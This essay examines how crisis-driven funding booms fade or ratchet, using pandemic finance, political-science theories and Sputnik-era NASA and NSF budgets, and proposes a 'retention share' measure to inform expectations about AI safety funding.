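# Panic, neglect and AI safety: what earlier shock-driven funding booms show

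## What the panic-and-neglect cycle is and how to see it in a budget

The panic-and-neglect cycle is a pattern in which spending on prevention rises during a crisis and falls once the crisis has passed. The term comes from global health, where it describes how governments and donors pay for defences against epidemics. Each cycle begins with a shock, a sudden event that makes a risk visible to the public and to those who control budgets. Legislatures vote emergency money, health agencies hire staff, and laboratories buy equipment. After the outbreak ends, the money gradually goes to other uses and many of the staff leave. When a new disease appears, countries have much the same defences as they had before the last one. *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025), an editorial in a regional Lancet journal, describes several such cycles and asks whether the agreement that member states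 of the World Health Organization (WHO) reached after COVID-19 will end them.

Spending sometimes falls after a crisis but settles above its pre-crisis level, a pattern called a ratchet. During a boom, it is hard to tell whether spending will follow that pattern or fall all the way back. People who work on AI safety (research, policy and field-building aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI) face this uncertainty now, because their field has grown quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

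### From global health to AI

Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, did much to popularize the phrase "panic and neglect". He told a conference in Oxford that the world's reaction to pandemics runs "panic, neglect, panic, neglect" (Edwards, 2017, *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*). He cited his own fundraising as evidence. Fifteen donors had shown interest in a new World Bank facility for paying for outbreak response, but by April 2017 only Japan and Germany remained. A month later, the phrase appeared in the title of the World Bank's *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017). *Financing of international collective action for epidemic and pandemic preparedness* (Yamey, Schäferhoff, Aars and colleagues, 2017) used nearly the same words.

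The idea is a little older than the phrase "panic and neglect". Duck of Minerva's *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (2020) credits Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca with describing a "fear-apathy cycle" in 2016. They worried that panicking governments would resort to draconian and undemocratic measures, which budget figures don't capture. In October 2019, about two months before COVID-19 appeared, Gro Harlem Brundtland and Elhadj As Sy of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board used the newer phrase in a Project Syndicate article that asked readers to imagine a lethal influenza spreading around the world in days.

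Writers have since applied the phrase to other fields. David Hickton, a former US attorney, used it for computer security in The Hill's *Move our pandemic, cybersecurity strategies from 'panic and neglect'*. He described the protection of voting systems as an exception, because federal and state governments funded it after the 2016 election and kept their attention on it. Comparing booms is useful because they fade at different rates.

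Writers began applying the cycle to AI after ChatGPT's release. Akash Wasil, in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, observed that policymakers' interest in AI had surged since the release, and he offered American pandemic preparedness as a model for handling AI emergencies. Carl Shulman, who writes on catastrophic risks, drew a gloomier lesson from pandemics. He noted in a forum comment that severe pandemics were still neglected after COVID-19, and argued for watching whether media attention would lead more than a few hundred people to work on AI risk. By March 2025 Fox, in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, thought that the public had already looked away since the "ChatGPT moment", leaving politicians with little to gain from safety work. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* instead predicts that substantial AI regulation will arrive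 by default, and argues that advocates should worry about its quality.

Earlier booms are among the few things we can check these forecasts against. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for case studies of warning shots (events that show a larger future danger without being the feared catastrophe) and of what turned the reaction into effective change. For funding, that means finding out how much of each increase lasted. Public budgets contain the answer, but they list several different kinds of sums, and the reader has to know which kind each figure is.

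### What a budget figure can hide

Suppose a newspaper reports that a government is putting a billion dollars into pandemic preparedness. The billion may be a request, a ceiling, permission to sign contracts, or cash that has left the treasury. The American system separates these more clearly than most, and the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) lays out the sequence. The President proposes a sum, which Congress can change or drop. According to Shulman, the Biden administration asked Congress to approve a pandemic prevention bill that he thought rather good, and Congress turned it down because it still saw the matter as a low priority. Congress usually passes a separate law that authorises a programme and sometimes caps its funding, but this law provides no cash. The money comes with an appropriation, which grants budget authority, the legal power to take on financial obligations. The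 agency then signs contracts and hires staff, and the payments that follow are outlays.

Agencies can spend money long after Congress appropriates it. Budget authority may last one year, several years or indefinitely (GAO, 2005). An agency whose authority lasts more than a year can keep paying crisis bills well after Congress stops voting crisis funds, so outlays may fall gradually while appropriations drop sharply. Congress can also take back money it has appropriated, as it did in 2025 when it cancelled $9.4 billion at the President's proposal, according to the White House.

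Much of the money in a boom comes from outside the ordinary budget. When a need is too urgent to wait for the regular annual bill, Congress adds money through what GAO defines as a supplemental appropriation. The base budget is what the programme receives in ordinary annual budgets, without these additions. A funding cliff is the abrupt fall when the one-off money ends and the base budget has not risen to replace it. A chart that combines supplementals with the base budget shows a spike but hides whether the base budget changed, and leaving supplementals out may hide the boom entirely.

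Base budgets can also shrink gradually. Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020), in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, found consistent reductions from 2003 to 2018 in the Hospital Preparedness Program, which they describe as the only federal source of money for healthcare system readiness. Over much of the same period, the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, increased their spending on prevention, so a combined total would obscure both trends.

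International aid can be counted as commitments, which are money promised, often over several years, or as disbursements, which are money paid out. If a donor pledges $300 million over three years, a table of commitments may show the whole sum in the year of the pledge, while a table of disbursements shows perhaps $100 million in each of the three years, or less if the donor loses interest. Commitments therefore exaggerate both the panic and the neglect. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues, 2023) estimates aid from disbursements for 1990 to 2021, which makes its series one of the better ones for seeing the cycle.

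Their figures also show that measured funding depends heavily on which spending is counted. In 2020 and 2021, donors gave $1.8 billion for pandemic preparedness in low-income and middle-income countries and $37.8 billion for the health response to COVID-19. Response money pays for treating patients and vaccinating people during an emergency, so it should fall when the emergency ends. A series that combines the two will show a collapse after every epidemic, whatever happens to preparedness funding. The breadth of the category matters as much. Among the earlier estimates that Micah and colleagues collected for 2013, one was $4.7 billion for global health functions of all kinds, and another was $0.18 billion for epidemic preparedness and response alone.

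Some declines in spending are planned. A government that builds a laboratory or stockpiles masks spends heavily once and then pays only for upkeep. McKinsey's *Panic, neglect, panic, neglect*, from a consultancy with an interest in advising on such programmes, recommends this pattern for pandemic spending, with a large investment over a couple of years and a smaller steady sum afterwards. The World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) records that the working group behind the 2017 report also wanted aid to concentrate on large one-off capital expenses that poor countries could not afford. Spending can fall after such purchases without neglect, which begins when the masks expire and nobody replaces them, or when the laboratory has no technicians.

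### The retention share

A single number can summarise how much of a boom survived. The retention share is

(later spending − pre-shock spending) ÷ (peak spending − pre-shock spending),

with every sum in the prices of the same year. A share of 1 means that the whole increase lasted, and 0 means that spending returned to where it started. A negative share means that the programme ended up poorer than before the shock.

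Suppose a programme receives 100 in the year before a shock, 500 at the peak soon after it, and 220 ten years later. The boom added 400, of which 120 is left, so the share retained is 120 ÷ 400 = 0.30. If prices rose by 28% over the decade, the later 220 buys only what 220 ÷ 1.28, or about 172, would have bought at the start. The surviving gain is then 72 and the share retained falls to 0.18, so inflation accounts for two fifths of the apparent retention.

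One-off purchases push the number the other way. If 150 of the peak went on a stockpile that needed buying only once, the recurring peak was 350, and the same later budget looks healthier:

| Way of counting | Before | Peak | Ten years later | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums as printed | 100 | 500 | 220 | 0.30 |
| Adjusted for inflation | 100 | 500 | 172 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted, stockpile left out of the peak | 100 | 350 | 172 | 0.29 |

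Inflation matters here because legislatures often leave a budget line unchanged. Since 1977, according to the White House, Congress has passed all its regular appropriations on time for only three fiscal years. For the others, it has usually relied on stop-gap laws that fund agencies at a specified level. If that level is last year's sum, the budget looks stable, but inflation makes it a small cut in real terms.

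The share can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. In the example, the programme lost more than four fifths of its boom but is still 72% larger in real terms than before the shock, and an advocate could honestly quote either figure. The formula also doesn't separate the effect of the shock from growth that would have happened anyway. If the programme had already been growing by 3% a year after inflation, it would have grown from 100 to 134 in ten years without the shock, and nearly half of the surviving gain would not be due to the panic.

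Real series are usually shorter than this and have more gaps. In one set of estimates that Micah and colleagues cite, aid for epidemic preparedness and response rose from $0.18 billion in 2013 to $1.01 billion in 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, then fell to $0.48 billion by 2017. The retention share is about 0.36, without adjusting for inflation. But the decline may have continued after 2017, the true peak may have come in a year nobody measured, and the figures include money for response as well as preparedness. The historical sections below use the retention share where the data allow, with the dates and the type of figure.

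A high retention share would still not prove that a country was safe, because it measures whether the money stayed, not whether anyone spent it on the right danger. Hickton recalls that Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, rated the United States the best-prepared country in the world a few months before COVID-19. Britain had an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recounts that its planners did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could pass on.

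### Money, people and organisations

Money is the easiest part of a boom to count, but a budget doesn't always show whether what it paid for still exists. Trained people and organisations with legal duties may remain after the funding ends, or may disappear while the budget line continues.

People who arrive for an emergency can leave quickly afterwards. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Mental Health and Psychosocial Support*, a study of the COVID-19 response in Africa, a health ministry official said that outside partners "all leave and go away on different programmes". Their knowledge goes with them unless they have trained local people, in which case the skills can survive years of low funding. *The Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Emergency and the erosion of global health security* counts funding disruptions among the causes of new outbreaks, but it also credits preparedness gains made across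 Africa since the West African epidemic with making it possible to identify an outbreak and then share the virus's sequence.

Organisations can last because their duties are written into law. When Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, it gave the office legal duties, such as running drills and advising the President, that stand until Congress repeals them, but the law does not ensure that the office has staff. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a Chatham House study of how governments might prepare for an AI crisis, describes a similarly mixed record internationally. The Financial Stability Board, which governments created out of an existing forum after the 2008 crash, is still central to financial monitoring almost twenty years later, whereas COVID-19, in Chatham House's judgement, produced little or no lasting international arrangements for similar threats.

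An organisation may also survive but stop watching for threats. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* compares several countries whose vigilance had weakened to varying degrees before 2020. It calls for legal and institutional safeguards for preparedness programmes, and for independence for the units that warn of threats. A budget table would not show this decline. Staff numbers in full-time equivalents (one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among part-timers) show some of it, but the rest is visible only in whether the organisation still runs its drills and whether anyone acts on the results.

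## Why money follows a shock and why it fades

Governments often know about a danger long before they spend money on it. Experts had repeatedly warned that floods could overwhelm the levees of California's Central Valley. Large-scale work began only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, even though the hurricane did not raise California's flood risk (Healy and Malhotra, 2009, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*). The next year, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Researchers have several explanations for such delays, and each implies something different about how long the money will last.

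### Public attention

The American economist Anthony Downs blamed boredom. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that the American public rarely keeps its attention on one domestic issue for long, even if the problem continues. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, some experts are alarmed but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when it does.
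2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic event wakes the public, and people believe that the country can solve the problem soon.
3. People then realise the cost. A solution needs a great deal of money, and many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem, as motorists benefit from the traffic that makes smog.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about the matter, and others are bored. Usually another issue is just entering its own second stage.
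5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that the government created at the height of interest are still there.

On this account a budget should climb quickly in the second stage and slip in the fourth. It should not fall all the way back, because Downs thought that new institutions "almost always persist" and that an issue gets more attention after the cycle than before it. People usually cite his cycle for the decline rather than for this lasting gain. His own example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the War on Poverty and still existed in 1972. But the Nixon administration began to dismantle it the following year, and its smaller successor closed in 1981, although some of its programmes, such as Head Start for preschool children, outlived both.

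Downs thought the cycle was likely only for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting to watch. A prevention programme that works always has the last trait, because the events it prevents cannot be filmed.

Price-Smith and Porecca's fear-apathy cycle applies this argument to epidemics, but with errors of judgement rather than boredom as the cause. Ashley Fox, a health policy scholar, explains that the cycle rests on two biases. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember examples (the availability heuristic), and they react to a worst case without considering how likely it is (probability neglect). An epidemic leaves a vivid memory, so governments overreact. The memory then fades, and Price-Smith and Porecca describe the investments in health infrastructure and staff as "fleeting", which implies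 a retention share near zero.

A well-handled epidemic can make the next one harder to prepare for. Fox suggests that people were falsely confident about COVID-19 because they remembered that two related viruses, SARS and MERS, had not spread very far, and forgot how much work had gone into containing them. This theory uses one bias to explain both alarm and complacency, so it can fit almost any reaction after the fact. Fox's remarks about particular diseases are easier to test. She says Zika alarmed people because it harmed unborn children, whereas COVID-19 looked like influenza and mostly killed the old. If she is right, the size of a boom should depend on how frightening a disease seems as well as on how many people it kills.

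### Advocates with a plan ready

An alarmed public wants action, but a legislature still has to decide what to fund. To study how such decisions come about, the political scientist John Kingdon used 247 interviews with people in and around the American federal government in the late 1970s, mostly about health and transport. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run largely independently: problems that compete for officials' attention, proposals that specialists refine for years, and politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then try to attach their proposal to the problem while politicians are willing to act.

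Policy windows close quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the matter by passing a law, or they may fail once and decline to try again. The event may drop out of the news, the people who cared about it may change jobs, or nobody may have a workable proposal. We should therefore expect money from a shock to go mainly to plans that already existed, and a shock without a plan to produce little beyond relief. Kingdon's theory explains less about whether money stays on the agenda than about how it gets there. Whether it stays depends on what advocates passed while the window was open, and a permanent programme gives them more to defend than an emergency supplemental does.

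Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, asked why similar disasters open policy windows in some fields and not in others. *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or suggest worse harm to come, are concentrated in a place or community, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. He measured their effects by coding testimony at congressional hearings and comparing it with news coverage.

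The sharpest contrast is between earthquakes and hurricanes. Seismologists and structural engineers had a professional interest in research and building standards, and they used each large earthquake to press for both. They already had a federal earthquake programme, which Congress created in 1977. Hurricanes did damage more often, but no comparable group argued for stronger buildings or less construction on the coast, partly because hurricane scientists worked mainly on forecasting. The hearings after hurricanes focused on relief. Industrial accidents differ from both because there is a company to blame. Oil spills mobilised environmental groups on one side and the industry on the other. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. After nuclear accidents, the two sides fought over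 what the accident meant.

In his later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland examined whether anyone learns from these events, covering the attacks of September 2001, aviation security, earthquakes and hurricanes. He counted a change in the law as learning only if the event had raised attention, groups had mobilised, participants had argued about causes and remedies, and the new policy had followed from that argument. He found learning in some fields and much less in others, and found that lessons could fade before anyone had fully applied them. His work implies that two programmes which grow after the same disaster may have quite different futures, depending on who continues to take part in the hearings.

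### What voters reward

Politicians may have another reason to let preparedness lapse, which is that it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra tested this with the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They matched results in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties (Alaska does not report by county) with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They sorted the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. Their basic equation was

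incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + error.

Relief and preparedness spending each enter the regression as the natural logarithm of one plus the dollars spent per person in the three years before the election. The county effect controls for permanent features of a county, such as being on a hurricane coast, and the year effect controls for nationwide changes. The estimates therefore come from changes within counties.

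In a fuller version of the equation, the coefficient on relief was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. A rise in relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The coefficient on preparedness was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Federal budgets looked much as these incentives would suggest:

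| Federal spending per person, three years before the election | 1988 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | $5.00 | $68.18 |
| Preparedness, without firefighting grants | $1.41 | $0.53 |

Including the firefighting grants, most of which were related to terrorism, would raise the 2004 preparedness figure to $3.55. Counties with more damage received more relief but not detectably more preparedness money, so ordinary disasters do not seem to start a preparedness boom.

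The neglected spending appears to have been a good investment. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, and found that 1% more spending was associated with 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so an extra 1% of spending, or $6.7 million, saved $49.4 million. That is $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in a single four-year cycle. The benefit shrinks in later cycles because flood works wear out (they assumed 6% a year) and future savings are worth less today (4% a year). Each cycle's benefit is the previous one divided by about 1.48, and the series adds up to 7.37 ÷ 0.48, or about $15.

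The standard error of the damage estimate alone implies a 95% range of about $3 to $27 around that $15. The figure is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra warn that an additional project would probably return less.

They also tried to find out why voters ignored such a bargain. If voters were losing track of which president had paid, they should at least have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they did not. Larger projects earned no more votes than small ones. The best clue was that voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but ignored collective relief such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending is collective, and the 0.4% that went to individuals was too little to show whether voters would have rewarded such payments.

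A very large disaster can change priorities for a time. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as the top concern, though the two questions differ, so the true drop was smaller. The response to Hurricane Betsy is a better example of fading priorities. After Betsy struck the city in 1965, the federal government expanded its levee works and planned to finish them by 1978. They were still incomplete when Katrina struck, 27 years after the planned completion date.

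Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Extra prevention spending gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as extra relief spending. The researchers also found eleven general-election referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects.

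Both results can be right, because Healy and Malhotra studied votes for presidents whose preparedness spending most people had probably never heard of, while Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what the governor had done. Politicians may also misread the public. Research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which the 2035 Initiative summarises in *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. On this reading, preparedness budgets shrink because few people see them, and publicity could protect them.

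The evidence for that hope is thin. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote held up about 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain it. The Bush administration still cancelled the programme in February 2001. On the same day, an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where, by one account, Project Impact's work limited the damage. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey questions in 2023, respondents still put prevention first, but support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice the fall for relief.

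### What a boom leaves behind

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones describe long periods of stable policy broken by short bursts of change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. In quiet periods, negative feedback keeps policy steady, because when one group gains too much, its rivals mobilise and pull policy back. In a burst, positive feedback takes over. Public worry leads politicians to talk about an issue, which makes the public worry more. Governments create, rebuild or abolish institutions during these bursts, and the resulting institutions shape policy in the next quiet period.

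A budget should therefore jump to a new level and then change only slightly from year to year. The inertia that kept spending low before the shock helps to keep it high afterwards, provided that the burst created an institution as well as supplying money. But a burst can also harm a programme. In their earlier book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones showed how postwar enthusiasm for nuclear power led to a set of protective institutions in Washington, which critics later broke up.

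Downs offered no measurements for his claim that institutions persist, so Peters and Hogwood set out to provide some in their 1985 paper, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They tracked organisations rather than budgets because a budget can grow without any politician taking an interest, for example when more people qualify for a benefit. They recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

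That number supports a ratchet less firmly than it seems to. Housing, which is not among the five, also peaked in the 1940s but was no more active afterwards. The periods are also unequal, since the "1930s" cover about seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve. Transport, one of the five, was less active per year after its peak than before. Defence and welfare still fit the pattern when measured per year. The study also found that governments often replace the bodies they create in a rush. In commerce, replacements rose from 38% of all recorded changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Someone who checks only whether the original agency still exists will therefore mistake some replacements for closures.

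The idea that public spending ratchets up goes back to Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman, two British economists who studied government spending in the United Kingdom from 1890 to 1955. *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) argues that in normal times spending cannot outgrow the taxes people will tolerate. A major war raises the level they will tolerate. When the war ends, military spending falls, but taxes do not return to their old level, and the government finds other uses for the revenue. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect. They added that wars expose social problems that governments then feel obliged to deal with. British public spending was about an eighth of national output before the First World War and about a quarter in the 1920s.

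Later statistical tests of the displacement effect have given mixed results, and much of the British increase in the 1920s was interest on war debt rather than new commitments. The theory also concerns a government's total spending. A war can leave the state permanently larger while the army shrinks, and an epidemic could leave a health ministry with more money while its outbreak laboratories close. The mechanism also depends on people getting used to higher taxes. Borrowing to pay for an emergency supplemental doesn't get them used to higher taxes, so by Peacock and Wiseman's reasoning that money should be the first to go. Fees that an industry pays every year are closer to the mechanism they described.

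### Telling decay from a ratchet

Decay and a ratchet begin to separate a few years after the spike:

| What to look at | Decay | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|
| Base budget once supplementals have run out | Back on its pre-shock path | Above that path |
| Next round of general cuts | Loses more than neighbouring programmes | Loses about as much as they do |
| Staff and legal duties | Posts stay empty and duties lapse | Staff still do the work, perhaps in a successor body |
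| Spending on the eve of the next shock | About where it stood before the last one | Clearly higher |

The last row is the strongest evidence, but it takes the longest to collect and requires a long period without a new shock. If an outbreak or accident occurs every three or four years, spending may stay high only because the next shock comes before spending can fall, and a chart of that spending will look like a ratchet until the first calm decade.

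Timing can help to show which explanation is right. If public attention sustains the money, programmes that grew after the same shock should shrink together as news coverage declines. If organised advocates matter more, the programmes with a profession behind them should keep more of their gains than the others. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that planning, surveillance and spare capacity should also be easier to cut than spending that reaches identifiable people, because nobody receives that money directly.

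## Sputnik and American science, 1957 to the mid-1970s

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Six weeks earlier it had tested an intercontinental missile, and a rocket powerful enough to launch a satellite could also carry a warhead to another continent. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) describes the American reaction as a mixture of chagrin and alarm. Americans knew the United States might have been first if it had launched its own satellite on a military missile, and they feared the country had fallen far behind in nuclear-armed missiles. President Eisenhower did not believe he was in a satellite race and thought the reaction excessive, but he agreed to spend more on defence than he considered necessary.

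### Growth before the satellite

American research budgets were already rising before Sputnik. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), federally funded research and development rose from 0.82% of GDP in 1955 to 1.31% in 1957, then peaked at 1.86% in 1964. On these figures, the share grew almost as much in the two years up to Sputnik as in the next seven.

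The jump comes later in a second official series, from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1999, Historical Tables*. There, federal R&D outlays grow from $1.9 billion in 1955 to $2.7 billion in 1957, then double from $3.2 billion in 1958 to $6.4 billion in 1959. Defence research accounts for nine tenths of that last increase, and a change this abrupt is probably due in part to a new definition of research. The Science Coalition's *Federal Funding of Scientific Research*, a timeline from an advocacy group, says Congress doubled federal R&D spending in the four years after Sputnik. Over the same period, spending rose by about half in the NCSES figures and tripled in the budget tables. In both official series, growth began before the satellite.

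That growth might not have lasted. Michael Teitelbaum, whose book *Falling Behind?* traces several booms in American science, argues that the postwar boom in training physicists was faltering in 1956 and 1957 and that Sputnik revived it. The calculations below count all growth after 1957 as part of the boom, so they probably overstate Sputnik's effect.

### What the government did in 1958

Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, held hearings on satellites and missiles between November 1957 and January 1958, and his subcommittee unanimously called for more spending on both. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) for projects that did not belong to any one armed service. Most of its early projects concerned space.

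The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October 1958, but most of its people and projects already existed, as we would expect from Kingdon's account of policy windows. Its core was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had 8,000 employees and a budget of about $100 million. About 200 people came from the Navy's satellite project, and some 5,000 later came from the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun. NASA had $330.9 million for its first fiscal year, according to Van Nimmen and colleagues. Congress had voted $101.1 million of this for NACA, and $146.6 million came from the Defense Department, including $59.2 million from ARPA. Congress had appropriated only $83.2 million, a quarter of the total, to NASA itself. That share understates what was new, because some of the ARPA money was also a response to Sputnik.

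Supporters of federal aid to education had a plan ready too. Their bills had failed for years, but after Sputnik they could present student loans as a defence measure, and the National Defense Education Act became law in September 1958. In its first year, the National Science Foundation reported, the act put $30.5 million into loan funds at 1,201 colleges and universities, paid for 1,000 graduate fellowships, and set up 19 centres for the study of foreign languages and regions. Only 46% of the fellowships went to students of biology, the physical sciences or mathematics.

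The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities, grew faster than any other existing agency covered here. Its obligations (the grants and contracts it committed to pay) rose from $50 million in fiscal year 1958 to $133 million in 1959. Support for basic research programmes rose from about $25 million to almost $65 million. About half of the total increase went to education, such as summer courses for science teachers.

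In November 1957 Eisenhower also appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser, and moved an existing advisory committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee had no programmes of its own to fund, so its influence depended on whether the President wanted to listen.

### NASA's budget, year by year

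No single series covers the whole period, so the table below uses NACA's budget for 1958, NASA's obligations for 1959 to 1961 and, from 1962, outlays from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. The deflators, which convert each sum to 1966 prices, come from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*. The shares of federal spending before 1962 are estimates.

| Year | NASA, $ million | NASA in 1966 prices, $ million | NASA's share of federal spending | Federally funded R&D as share of GDP |
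|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 100 | 113 | 0.1% | 1.45% |
| 1959 | 299 | 330 | 0.3% | 1.57% |
| 1960 | 487 | 532 | 0.5% | 1.64% |
| 1961 | 908 | 979 | 0.9% | 1.69% |
| 1962 | 1,257 | 1,339 | 1.2% | 1.68% |
| 1963 | 2,552 | 2,687 | 2.3% | 1.83% |
| 1964 | 4,171 | 4,335 | 3.5% | 1.86% |
| 1965 | 5,092 | 5,203 | 4.3% | 1.78% |
| 1966 | 5,933 | 5,933 | 4.4% | 1.74% |
| 1967 | 5,425 | 5,257 | 3.4% | 1.69% |
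| 1968 | 4,722 | 4,412 | 2.7% | 1.59% |
| 1969 | 4,251 | 3,803 | 2.3% | 1.50% |
| 1970 | 3,752 | 3,186 | 1.9% | 1.40% |
| 1971 | 3,382 | 2,730 | 1.6% | 1.31% |
| 1972 | 3,423 | 2,636 | 1.5% | 1.25% |
| 1973 | 3,312 | 2,439 | 1.3% | 1.16% |
| 1974 | 3,255 | 2,238 | 1.2% | 1.12% |
| 1975 | 3,269 | 2,044 | 1.0% | 1.10% |

Sputnik led to the creation of NASA, but a second shock in 1961 and the Moon goal that followed it account for most of the agency's budget. In January 1961 Eisenhower's last budget requested $1.11 billion for NASA, and his budget office had rejected the agency's plans for what would follow Mercury, the first programme to put Americans in space. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April. On 25 May President Kennedy proposed landing an American on the Moon before the decade ended, and by the next day the request had risen to $1.78 billion. About 15% of the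 real increase up to the 1966 peak had happened by the end of June 1961.

NASA's retention share in 1975 was (2,044 − 113) ÷ (5,933 − 113), or 0.33. Without the adjustment for inflation it would have been 0.54. The share also depends on whether one-off purchases are counted in the peak. Leaving out the $572 million NASA spent on construction in 1966 raises it to 0.37. Apollo, the Moon programme, could also count as a one-off purchase. It never took more than 60% of NASA's effort. If it took the full 60% in 1966, the rest of the agency peaked at about $2.4 billion, and the share rises to 0.85. This is an upper limit, but it shows how much of the fall came from finishing Apollo.

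The decline then stopped, and from 1975 to 1980 NASA's outlays stayed between $2.0 billion and $2.2 billion in 1966 prices. The agency had lost two thirds of its gain but was still spending about eighteen times NACA's pre-boom budget, which is a ratchet effect.

### The National Science Foundation kept more

The NSF came through much better than NASA, although one part of it did not:

| In 1966 prices, $ million | 1957 | Peak in the 1960s | 1975 | Retention share |
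|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA (NACA's 1958 budget as the baseline) | 113 | 5,933 | 2,044 | 0.33 |
| NSF, all obligations | 45 | 467 | 433 | 0.92 |
| NSF research | 25 | 329 | 363 | 1.11 |
| NSF education | 16 | 126 | 46 | 0.27 |
| All federally funded R&D | 7,200 | 14,200 | 11,400 | 0.60 |

The National Science Board's *Golden Age of Growth* celebrates the rise in NSF funding from $40 million in 1957 to $465 million in 1967. The NSF still had most of that gain in 1975, but money had shifted from education to research. Education received half of the first emergency increase but had lost nearly three quarters of its gain by 1975. By 1983, its funding was lower in real terms than before Sputnik. Research funding was higher in 1975 than at any time in the 1960s, partly because the NSF took over materials research laboratories that ARPA had founded.

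One explanation is that university scientists applied for research grants every year and had a direct interest in defending them, while teachers who had attended a summer course had less reason to lobby for the next one. This fits Birkland's finding that organised professions keep attention on an issue, but two budget accounts in one agency are too few to prove it.

The last row also depends on how funding is measured. In real dollars, federally funded R&D was more than 50% higher in 1975 than in 1957, according to NCSES's *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D*. As a share of GDP it was lower, because the economy had grown faster than the research budget, and by that measure the retention share would be negative.

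### Why the money fell

NASA's outlays had already fallen by 36% in real terms by the end of fiscal year 1969, three weeks before the Moon landing of July 1969. That was more than half of the whole decline to 1975, so the simplest explanation, that the United States lost interest after reaching the Moon, doesn't quite fit. By the late 1960s NASA had built its launch sites and developed most of the Apollo hardware, and the programme needed less money each year. The landing had more effect on later plans. President Nixon's advisers proposed a space station and an eventual flight to Mars, but he approved only the Space Shuttle.

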